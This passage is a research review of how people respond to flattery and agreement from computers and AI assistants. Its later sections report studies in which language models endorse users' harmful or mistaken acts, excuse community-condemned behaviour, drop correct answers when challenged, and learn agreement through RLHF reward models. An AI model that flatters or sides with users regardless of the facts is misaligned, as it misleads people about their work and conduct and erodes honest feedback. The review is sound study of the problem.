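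Eun-Ju Lee tested the explanations more directly, using a trivia game in which players knew that the computer might give them wrong answers. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), Lee found that flattery improved people's impressions of the computer only among women, and only when it appeared as text with a cartoon character. The flattery also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions.

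If people like flattering computers because they aren't thinking (the mindlessness explanation), distraction should make the effect stronger. In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Lee (2010) gave some players a second task during the game. Players liked the flattering computer more than one that gave plain comments, but they doubted its claims more and dismissed its answers more often. These doubts disappeared among players busy with the second task. Similarly, Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers are slower to suspect a salesperson. Lee's result partly fits the mindlessness explanation, because attention led people to doubt the computer.

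Cartoon characters made people rate the computer more highly overall, but *The more humanlike, the better* (2010) reports that flattery was no more effective in a recorded human voice than in a synthetic one.

Lee's players were suspicious, but they may have doubted the computer's competence without suspecting a motive. Someone praised lavishly for knowing the capital of France may conclude that the program is crude and that its answers are probably unreliable too.

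### Why did it say that?

Punya Mishra's work comes closer to the question of motive. In 1986, Meyer, Mittag and Engler had shown that praise from a person can suggest a low opinion of the recipient's ability. If a teacher praises a pupil warmly for an easy sum, he may infer that she thinks he is slow, and if she criticises him for failing a hard one, he may infer that she expected more of him. To draw either inference, the pupil has to ask why the teacher said what she did.

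In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated the experiment with computers instead of human evaluators. People still responded to praise and blame, but they took the feedback at "face value" and didn't seem to think much about the intention behind it. Mishra later recalled in *AI's Honey Trap* that they preferred praise even for trivial successes on easy tasks.

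Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found something closer to the human pattern. People who got criticism from a computer in plain text reported more motivation, rated their own ability higher, and thought the computer was more intelligent. This would be hard to explain if people simply enjoyed a machine's praise and disliked its criticism. So Mishra's result doesn't show that people never look for a meaning behind a computer's feedback.

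If people do take a machine's praise at face value, they will miss any implied insult or ulterior motive, because noticing either means asking why the machine praised them. Not asking was reasonable enough with the programs of 2006. Mishra's computer had no opinion of anyone's ability, so its messages contained no hidden judgement for a participant to find. For the same reason, its praise gave him no grounds to feel clever.

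### The machine heuristic

People may also trust a machine because they believe machines are objective. This belief is called the machine heuristic, and people use it as a shortcut when they judge what a machine tells them. In The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?*, a New York Times report on chatbots and personal advice, one user says the bot's answers come from "analysis and data, not human emotions". He evidently thinks a friend's feelings would get in the way of good advice, and that a chatbot has no feelings to interfere.

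This isn't the same as thinking a machine is benevolent. In the model by Oktar and colleagues, a listener who thought a machine neither cared about him nor gained anything would have no reason to expect its advice to be good, and he would learn nothing from it. But people do learn from machines, usually without considering whether the machine means well. They believe a thermometer, for example, because they think its reading depends on the temperature.

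The user who trusts "analysis and data" seems to think of a chatbot in a similar way. But the absence of feelings or an ulterior motive doesn't show that an answer depends on the facts, since an assistant with neither could still call every business plan excellent.

People also seem to feel less judged by a machine than by a person. In *It's only a computer*, an animated character conducted health-screening interviews. Researchers told some participants that a person was controlling it and others that it was automatic, regardless of which was true. Those who believed it was automatic felt less reluctant to disclose personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression. People might care less about a machine's approval if they don't think it is judging them, but the machine heuristic suggests that they would give its verdict on their work more weight because they think it is impartial.

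### Less selfish and less kind

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, compared how people respond to offers from a human and from an AI agent acting for a seller. When the offer was worse than customers expected, they were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from the AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human.

Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions people perceive. A human seller looks greedy when asking for more than the expected price and generous when asking for less. Customers don't think an AI agent is capable of greed or generosity, so they react more mildly to both kinds of offer. Making the agent seem more human led people to see stronger intentions in it, and Garvey and colleagues suggest that sellers could use this to get due credit for a good offer.

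Garvey initially worried that people might have a "blind spot" when negotiating with an AI and accept an offer they would refuse from a person, according to the University of Kentucky's *AI bot vs live agent*. Chao and Choi similarly report in *When AI Is the Bearer of Bad News* that people accept bad news more readily when an AI has made the decision. An AI agent's price can serve a company's interests just as well as a human seller's, so customers who relax because the agent isn't greedy may overlook the company using it.

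These experiments involved offers rather than praise. A discount is worth the same whoever gives it, whereas a compliment can be valuable both as information about one's work and as a sign that somebody likes one. Suppose an assistant tells our novelist that his book is ready for publishers. If he reacts like the customers, he will see less self-interest in the praise than in a literary agent's, so he may be more willing to believe it. He will also see less kindness in it, so it may please him less than the same words from his neighbour.

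In that case, a machine's praise would be less endearing than a person's but more convincing. Human flattery seems to work mainly by making people like the flatterer. For someone deciding whether to send off a manuscript, convincing praise is more dangerous than endearing praise.

Lee's results count somewhat against this prediction, because her players liked the flattering computer more but believed it less. However, she measured whether they believed its trivia answers, not its compliments, and they had been warned about its mistakes. A better test would give people identical praise and tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agreement and also looked at how objective people found the AI.

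### Whose intentions?

A program can carry out someone's intentions without having any of its own. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) distinguishes the intentions of those who make a technology, those who give it to other people, and those who choose to use it. For example, a company might design a fitness app to sell subscriptions, an employer might give it to staff to reduce sick leave, and an employee might use it to lose weight.

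A person who opens an assistant to ask about his novel is probably thinking of his own purpose. He starts the conversation himself, unlike a shopper approached by a clerk. This may help explain how someone could distrust an AI company and still trust its assistant. He could answer cynically if surveyed about the company, yet never think of it while reading the assistant's praise. A survey question about trust in "AI" alone would mix up the two attitudes.

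People should notice the maker's or seller's purpose more easily when an assistant works openly for a brand. In *When Flattery Backfires*, 167 people took part in an online experiment with a branded AI agent that recommended products. When the agent flattered them, it seemed warmer but less authentic. Both impressions affected what they thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy from it, for each type of brand tested.

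People can doubt an AI agent's praise even when they know it comes from a machine. Participants who found the praise "inauthentic" may have thought of the brand's wish to sell, as readers of the department store's leaflet did, or they may have found it silly for software to admire their taste. The experiment compared a flattering agent with one that didn't flatter, so it can't show whether the same words from a human assistant would have aroused more suspicion.

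### Liking one machine and following another

If people trust machines because they seem objective, a machine that acts like a friend could lose some of that trust. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni that support this idea. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer, and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answers to match. In the second, participants made moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them, after hearing from an AI with a voice. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

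Scott-Sharoni had expected people to follow the agent they liked. She attributes the gap to automation bias, which she describes as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. On this explanation, a friendly manner makes people think of the agent as a person and treat its advice as cautiously as they would a person's.

Scott-Sharoni's third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can either cooperate or gain at the other's expense. People playing against a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those playing against a robotic one stayed steady. She had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. This fits the research by Garvey and colleagues quite well, since people have little reason to punish something that can't mean harm.

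The results were less clear in the fourth experiment, a driving simulation with a self-driving car, where people didn't consistently obey either type of agent. In Lee's *The more humanlike, the better*, however, less analytical or more intuitive players followed a computer with a recorded human voice more than one with a synthetic voice. A humanlike manner may therefore reduce an agent's influence with some users and increase it with others.

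In the trivia and moral experiments, asking people how much they liked each agent would have been misleading about which one influenced them. *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) found a related gap between what people reported and how they behaved. Participants did an online interview for a mock job and were told that the interviewer was either a human or a computer. The label changed how they responded to the interviewer, but not their impressions of it or how they said they felt about the interview.

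None of Scott-Sharoni's experiments tested flattery, but they suggest that its tone may matter. A user might be more suspicious of an assistant that gushes over his business plan than of one that dryly lists the plan's strengths. If so, the dry list could mislead him more when the praise is equally undeserved.

### Turning to AI because people can't be trusted

People who distrust other people may also turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust" in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would choose as a guide in each of 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They mostly preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones.

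Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained a statistical model to predict who chose AI in three situations where students had favoured it. In all three, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. Deferred trust predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak.

The models scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on average precision, but that measure tends to be high whenever most people make the same choice. A better guide is how often a model ranks a student who chose AI above one who didn't. The three models did this 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted individual choices correctly 61% to 71% of the time. In the group of situations where AI was most popular, students picked it about 74% of the time, so if these three were typical of the group, guessing "AI" for everybody would have done at least as well.

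Another problem is that the forced choice leaves a student who distrusts priests, peers and adults with only a chatbot and a voice assistant. She will choose AI more often even if distrusting people doesn't raise her opinion of it. To show that trust had moved from people to AI, researchers would need to lower someone's trust in people, perhaps by having a friend give her bad advice, and then test whether her trust in AI rose.

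Still, the idea is plausible for flattery in particular. One of the 30 situations was about finding out whether one is physically attractive. Friends have an obvious reason to be kind about this, so a student who has noticed how easily hers give compliments may prefer to ask a chatbot. She would be right to discount her friends' answers, but the chatbot's answer is only better if it would have told her she was unattractive if she were. She can't learn whether it would from her reasons for distrusting her friends.

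## What does agreement from an AI assistant do to its users?

The programs that psychologists used in the 1990s could praise a user's work but couldn't argue the user's side of a dispute. A modern assistant can read a man's account of a quarrel with his sister and explain, in several reasonable-sounding paragraphs, why he was right to walk out. Cheng and colleagues measured how often assistants side with users in this way and how doing so affects people's judgement of their own behaviour.

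### How often do assistants take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top comment said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

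On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The 49% is apparently a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, it covers both the general requests and the Reddit posts, so it seems to be the average of two gaps, 48 and 51 percentage points. People endorsed the user in 39% of the general requests, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would put them at only 58%.

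These percentages leave out most replies, because they took no explicit stance. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests counted. When every reply was included, most models still explicitly endorsed users more often than people did, but two small models, from Qwen and Mistral, did not.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared the writer half the time. Since every writer in the set was in the wrong, a model that was just bad at judging quarrels could get the same score as one that sided with everybody.

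A better test is to give a model both sides of the same quarrel. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using 1,591 conflicts and a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. In 25% of the conflicts, the model cleared whichever person was telling the story. That figure rose to 63% when they instructed the model to agree with users as far as possible, and fell to 19% when they instructed it to put accuracy first. The model may have been right to clear both people in some of these conflicts, because sometimes nobody is to blame.

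The same model conformed more on matters of opinion. Naveed and Fain gave it questions with two possible answers, along with a user's stated view. Without special instructions, its answer matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions. If its answers would otherwise have matched half the time, its conformity rate was between about 0.43 and 0.60, high enough to make its agreement weak evidence.

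The novelist would have trouble getting an honest opinion from this model, because its feedback would probably shift toward whatever opinion of the book he gave first. Naveed and Fain compared the model's feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the feedback was more positive with the remark about 80% of the time when the user claimed to have written the piece, 95% when he said he really liked it, and 2% when he said he really disliked it.

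### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that the community had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. Some read GPT-4o's reply, while others read a version that put the writer in the wrong. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified for one group and unjustified for the other.

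Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read agreement and people who read criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style (study 2a) | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | -1.45 (28%) |
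| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI (study 2b) | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | -1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (study 3) | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | -0.49 (10%) |

When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

People also preferred the assistant that agreed with them. They rated its replies as better, and in both the live chats and study 2a they said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. They trusted its ability 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more.

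Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from agreement and how much from criticism. They tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The percentages in the table imply what the averages were. People rated themselves a little above 5 after agreement in all three experiments, compared with about 3.3 after criticism in study 2a and about 4.2 after criticism in the live chats. Agreement seems to have left people about equally confident in every case, while criticism had less effect on people who were defending their own behaviour. However, the real conflicts also differed from the imagined ones, and some of these people may have been in the right.

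The critical assistant in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable whatever they were, so its verdict was no more informative than the agreeable assistant's. Someone ready to apologise after talking to it may have done nothing wrong. People became less willing to make amends after hearing agreement, which is worrying, but the live chats don't show that they should have made amends. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because the critical reply in those matched the community's verdict.

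### The same reply from a person

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system. The replies were identical, and AI had generated them all.

People rated the reply about 0.6 points higher for quality when they thought a human had written it, and they were more inclined to go back to its author. The largest difference was in moral trust, which is how truthful, considerate and well-meaning a source seems. They rated the supposed human 1.09 points higher on this, on a scale from 0 to 7. Agreement raised moral trust by less, 0.68 points.

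Yet whether the supposed author was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. With only about 200 people in each of its four groups, the study could have missed a modest difference, perhaps as large as half a point, judging by the uncertainty in the main results. But nothing suggests that the extra moral trust gave the human a comparable advantage in influence.

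Garvey and colleagues' research on sellers suggested that a machine's praise might be less endearing than a person's but more convincing. In Study 2b, the AI's agreement did earn it less goodwill than a person's, but the two were about equally convincing.

The ratings of moral trust measure something close to what the benevolence check is meant to assess. People rated the AI lower on moral trust than a person but accepted its verdict about as readily. They may have been judging the content of the reply instead of its source. The reply gave reasons why the writer was or wasn't at fault, and a good reason is still good when a machine produces it. But someone in a quarrel often can't tell whether the reasons are good, since he may not know how the other person saw the dispute.

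Study 2b varied who was speaking, but a stranger commenting on someone else's family quarrel has no obvious stake in the answer, and neither does an AI assistant. Because both sources seemed disinterested, the comparison can't show whether seeming disinterested made either of them more persuasive.

### Does an agreeable assistant seem objective?

In study 2b, agreement also did more to make people feel in the right, and to make them less willing to repair the relationship, when they thought the reply's source was objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity, meaning how far someone believes that a source judges without bias or interest, amplifies the effects of sycophancy.

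This may be true, and it would fit the machine heuristic. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so being persuaded could instead lead people to see a source as objective. Suppose thinking a source objective doesn't make it more persuasive, but people tend to call a verdict objective once it has persuaded them. The people who called the source objective would then include those whom agreement had convinced they were right and those whom criticism had convinced they were wrong. The gap between agreement and criticism would be unusually large in this group, as Cheng and colleagues found.

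To rule this out, researchers would have to vary how objective the source seemed to participants before they read its reply. They could, for example, tell half the participants that the source had a record of giving impartial advice.

Some participants described the agreeable assistant as fair, honest or free from bias. Stanford reports that people called the agreeable and critical versions objective at the same rate, and infers that users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, but the evidence for this is weak. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written comments for mentions of objectivity and found them in 7% of comments about the agreeable assistant and 8% of those about the critical one. Because more than nine in ten comments didn't mention objectivity, they give little idea of what most participants thought about it.

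The inference also seems to conflict with a remark by Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, who told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred. Both could be right if people know about sycophancy in general but fail to spot it in a particular reply. The replies were often hard to recognise as flattery. When one user admitted he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

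Political conversations provide clearer evidence about perceived bias. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side, and they differed only in whether that side was the user's.

This pattern may be weaker in quarrels than in politics. A person who asks whether he behaved badly is probably unsure of the answer, so criticism doesn't contradict a settled belief. Someone with firm views on gun control is more likely to attribute a chatbot's disagreement to bias.

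### Agreement about politics

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, another with a version that questioned them, and a third with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

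Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones did the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People consistently preferred and chose to use the chatbots that agreed with them.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of facts and validation, which agreement usually combines. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the user's position, while others validated or disagreed with it without giving facts. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for changes in how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, and validation was mainly responsible for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

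This result matters for the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misled its user by choosing which true facts to report. People in the experiment also responded to a selection of facts, but they weren't necessarily reasoning badly, since someone who hears three good arguments for a policy has some reason to become surer of it.

These experiments used chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, and an ordinary assistant may affect users differently. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, according to a summary reprinted by Human Progress. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted otherwise. The model was still measurably sycophantic, since it used flattering language and offered more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it.

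A reply that mostly favours someone's view can still make him less sure of it if it includes an objection he hadn't thought of. He already knows most of the arguments for his position, so three more may affect him less than one good objection, which may be new to him. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows why researchers can't predict an assistant's effect on opinions only by measuring how much it favours the user.

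Naveed and Fain found smaller effects on opinion. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one was the ordinary model, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the version they talked to didn't significantly affect how often they did so.

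However, how often people change their minds is a poor measure of agreement's effect, because an agreeable assistant should mostly strengthen the views people already lean toward. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and in 26 to 28% of those with the other three. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. These figures are consistent with the results of Rathje and colleagues. But the evidence on confidence weakened once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they had run, and the percentages for stronger opinions are only descriptive.

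### When does agreement look insincere?

An assistant's agreement can also make users suspicious. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. All four started from a balanced position. Two kept to it whatever the user said, while the other two moved towards the user's opinion. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and enthusiastic and the other was neutral in tone.

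Sun and Wang then asked how artificial and insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". The last question is close to asking whether people suspected flattery. They combined the answers into an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Chatbot kept a balanced position | Chatbot moved towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

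Agreement made the warm chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic, so it made almost no difference on average across the two tones. This fits the idea that gushing praise makes people more suspicious than dry praise does.

The effect of agreement on trust is less certain. Sun and Wang estimated it indirectly, using agreement's effect on how authentic people found the chatbot and the link between finding it authentic and trusting it. By this estimate, agreement lowered trust in the warm chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. But people who already trusted a chatbot for some other reason may have been more likely to call it authentic. Each group had only about 56 people, and the effect on authenticity was barely statistically significant.

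Agreement also seemed to increase trust in another way. People who talked to a chatbot that changed its position to agree with them felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in what it told them. This lower resistance was associated with more confidence in the chatbot's reliability. A warm, agreeable chatbot could therefore lose some trust by seeming fake but gain some by irritating people less.

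A result from Cheng and colleagues supports Sun and Wang's. In study 2a, half of the replies had a warm, informal style and the rest a machine-like one. Agreement clearly raised moral trust when the style was machine-like, but their estimates imply that it hardly did when the style was warm. The style made no detectable difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. People may have thought a little less of the character of a warm assistant that agreed with them, but still accepted what it told them about their quarrel.

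According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), users found the chatbot's changes of opinion much less noticeable when it dropped its compliments. One 22-year-old in the study thought it was "totally fine" for an AI to adjust if the user had valid arguments. Someone with this view can notice a change and still consider it authentic, taking it as a sign that the chatbot responds to valid arguments.

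Another participant, aged 26, said the chatbot seemed to agree with him. He had considered whether it was programmed to do so, but thought it agreed because he was making good points. A 24-year-old man who talked to the warm, agreeable chatbot found it disingenuous and compared it to a yes-man.

In Sun and Wang's study, neither agreement nor tone significantly affected what people thought of self-driving cars. The chatbots gave short answers in conversations that took a few minutes, and the non-agreeing versions stayed balanced instead of arguing against the user. Rathje and colleagues compared more sharply opposed chatbots in a much larger sample, so they were more likely to detect a change.

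### Do people prefer a less accurate assistant?

Naveed and Fain asked people to rate the four assistants on five-point scales. The accuracy-first assistant got 3.66 for respect, while the strongly sycophantic one got 4.47. The ordinary model got the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the accuracy-first assistant.

The four versions had similar general knowledge, each answering 53 to 54% of ordinary test questions correctly. But on separate questions where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first assistant's final answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. In terms of the formula for the value of agreement, the four had similar accuracy but very different conformity rates.

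People didn't trust the strongly sycophantic version significantly less than the ordinary model, even though it gave way much more readily. They had no real chance to notice this, because they were discussing policies and never saw the test questions. Naveed and Fain say that nobody knowingly preferred wrong answers.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the accuracy-first assistant. It disagreed more, but it may also have sounded colder, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. Sun and Wang's warm, balanced chatbot shows that an assistant can keep its position without seeming insincere. A 69-year-old participant liked how his chatbot "pleasantly countered" his statements.

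A second study tested whether agreeable feedback made people's work worse. Its 198 participants wrote two emails, one about a wrong order and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four assistants. People who used the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But the emails improved by similar amounts in every group, and their final quality did not differ significantly.

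A complaint about headphones is easy to write, and most people probably didn't have a serious misunderstanding for the assistant to correct. Sycophancy should do more damage when users do have one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2026), which Naveed and Fain cite, found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Novices are especially exposed because they need the assistant to tell them they are wrong and know too little to work it out themselves. In the novelist's case, a reader who only fixes his spelling is harmless if the book is already good but does a great deal of harm if the plot doesn't work.

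### Why do people accept the agreement?

People may accept an assistant's agreement because they see no motive behind it. Sun and Wang's results show that agreement in a neutral tone doesn't make people suspect the chatbot of trying to please them. But this lack of suspicion may not be what makes the agreement persuasive. Participants in study 2b gave the AI less credit for good intentions than they gave a person, rating it more than a point lower on moral trust, but it influenced them as much. If judgements about motive determined how far people followed advice, that difference should have had some visible effect.

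Another possibility is that people enjoy agreement and go along with whoever supplies it. This explains well why they rate agreeable assistants highly and want to use them again. It explains changes in belief less well, because Rathje and colleagues found that validation mostly affected enjoyment, while one-sided facts mostly affected attitudes. Disagreeable chatbots also changed people's attitudes, though people didn't enjoy them. Enjoyment could still matter a great deal over time, since someone who enjoys an assistant will go back to it and hear more one-sided facts.

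People may also take agreement as a sign of competence. The agreeable assistant's higher ability ratings fit this explanation, and so does the belief that sycophantic chatbots are unbiased. But agreement raised trust in the assistant's integrity about as much as trust in its ability. A good general impression of the assistant would explain both increases, even if people inferred nothing about its competence from its agreement.

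Researchers could separate these two explanations by varying how sure people are beforehand. If a man is 50% sure of a claim, the assistant's agreement is no evidence of its competence, because a good source and a useless one would be equally likely to agree with his guess. If he is 90% sure, agreement should raise his opinion of the assistant much more. If he rated its ability just as highly after it agreed with a guess, he would probably be responding to the pleasure of being agreed with.

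The simplest explanation for the changes in belief is that people respond to what the assistant tells them and don't notice what it leaves out. In the live chats, the agreeable assistant mentioned how the other person might see the conflict in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical one. A user who has heard about his own good intentions for eight rounds has little new reason to apologise. This explanation also fits the political experiments, where one-sided facts were important. It would also explain why a reply's tone and supposed author made so little difference to its influence, since neither changed its arguments.

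These experiments don't rule out a role for motive, because none of them changed what the assistant or its maker appeared to gain while keeping the agreement the same. Dickoff did something like this with human evaluators. Researchers could do it with an assistant by showing everyone the same agreeable reply and telling one group that the assistant's maker earns more the longer people chat, a second that a university runs it and gains nothing either way, and a third that it takes the user's side in almost every quarrel.

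If the profit motive made the reply less convincing, people would have been relying partly on the assistant's apparent lack of a stake. If it made no difference, that apparent lack of a stake would not explain sycophancy's influence well, and telling users about a company's commercial interests would probably do little to protect them. People in the last group would have the best reason to discount the reply, because they would know it would probably have sided with them whatever they had done.

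## Whose interest does an assistant's agreement serve?

It is easy to say who hopes to gain when an employee flatters his manager, but harder when an assistant tells the novelist that his book is ready for publishers. The company that made the assistant has never heard of the novel, and perhaps nobody there intended any flattery. Knowing how assistants come to give such praise helps show whose interest it serves.

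### How ratings turn into agreement

A developer starts by training a language model to predict large amounts of text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. Researchers most often blame sycophancy on the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like an answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

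Suppose a user says that people use only 10% of their brains. Some raters believe this and choose the answer that agrees, while others choose it because the correction sounds rude. If this happens often enough on different topics, a reward model will predict raters' choices better by scoring answers higher when they match the user's view. The assistant then becomes more agreeable, although nobody asked for that and every rater may have chosen honestly.

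Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in the assistants of the time. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of questions when users asked "Are you sure?" To find the cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Of 23 features, matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

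Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare answers that agreed with a popular misconception against answers that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections came without explanation. When the correction included reasons, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still did so 45% of the time.

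Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them. They couldn't look anything up, and probably couldn't tell which answer was right. Some sycophancy may therefore come from raters' ignorance and have little to do with vanity.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training began, and that only some kinds of sycophancy increased during it.

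Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this stage makes the problem worse. In their idealised version of training, the final probability of an answer *y* to a message *x* is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π<sub>base</sub> is the probability that the model would have given that answer beforehand, *r* is the answer's reward, and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time, and answers that agree earn one point more than answers that correct the user. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model now agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 14% and 5%.

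So a slight preference for agreement in the ratings can become a strong tendency to agree in the assistant, but only on questions where the reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

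Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. A rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer agreement, and users who rate answers to their own messages always share it.

Later research at Meta suggests that raters deserve less of the blame than they usually get. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who weren't. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by about 9 and 11 percentage points in two collections, but by only 1.5 points in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right.

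But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Crowdworkers in another of the collections favoured it by only 3. This fits the suspicion about people who rate answers to their own messages, although across all claims the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's voters did.

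Developers also use AI models as raters, and these can reward agreement even though they have no feelings to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on instructions for 20 such values, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that rewarded the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it, but it shows how a developer who tries to make a model kinder could also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't.

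### The GPT-4o update

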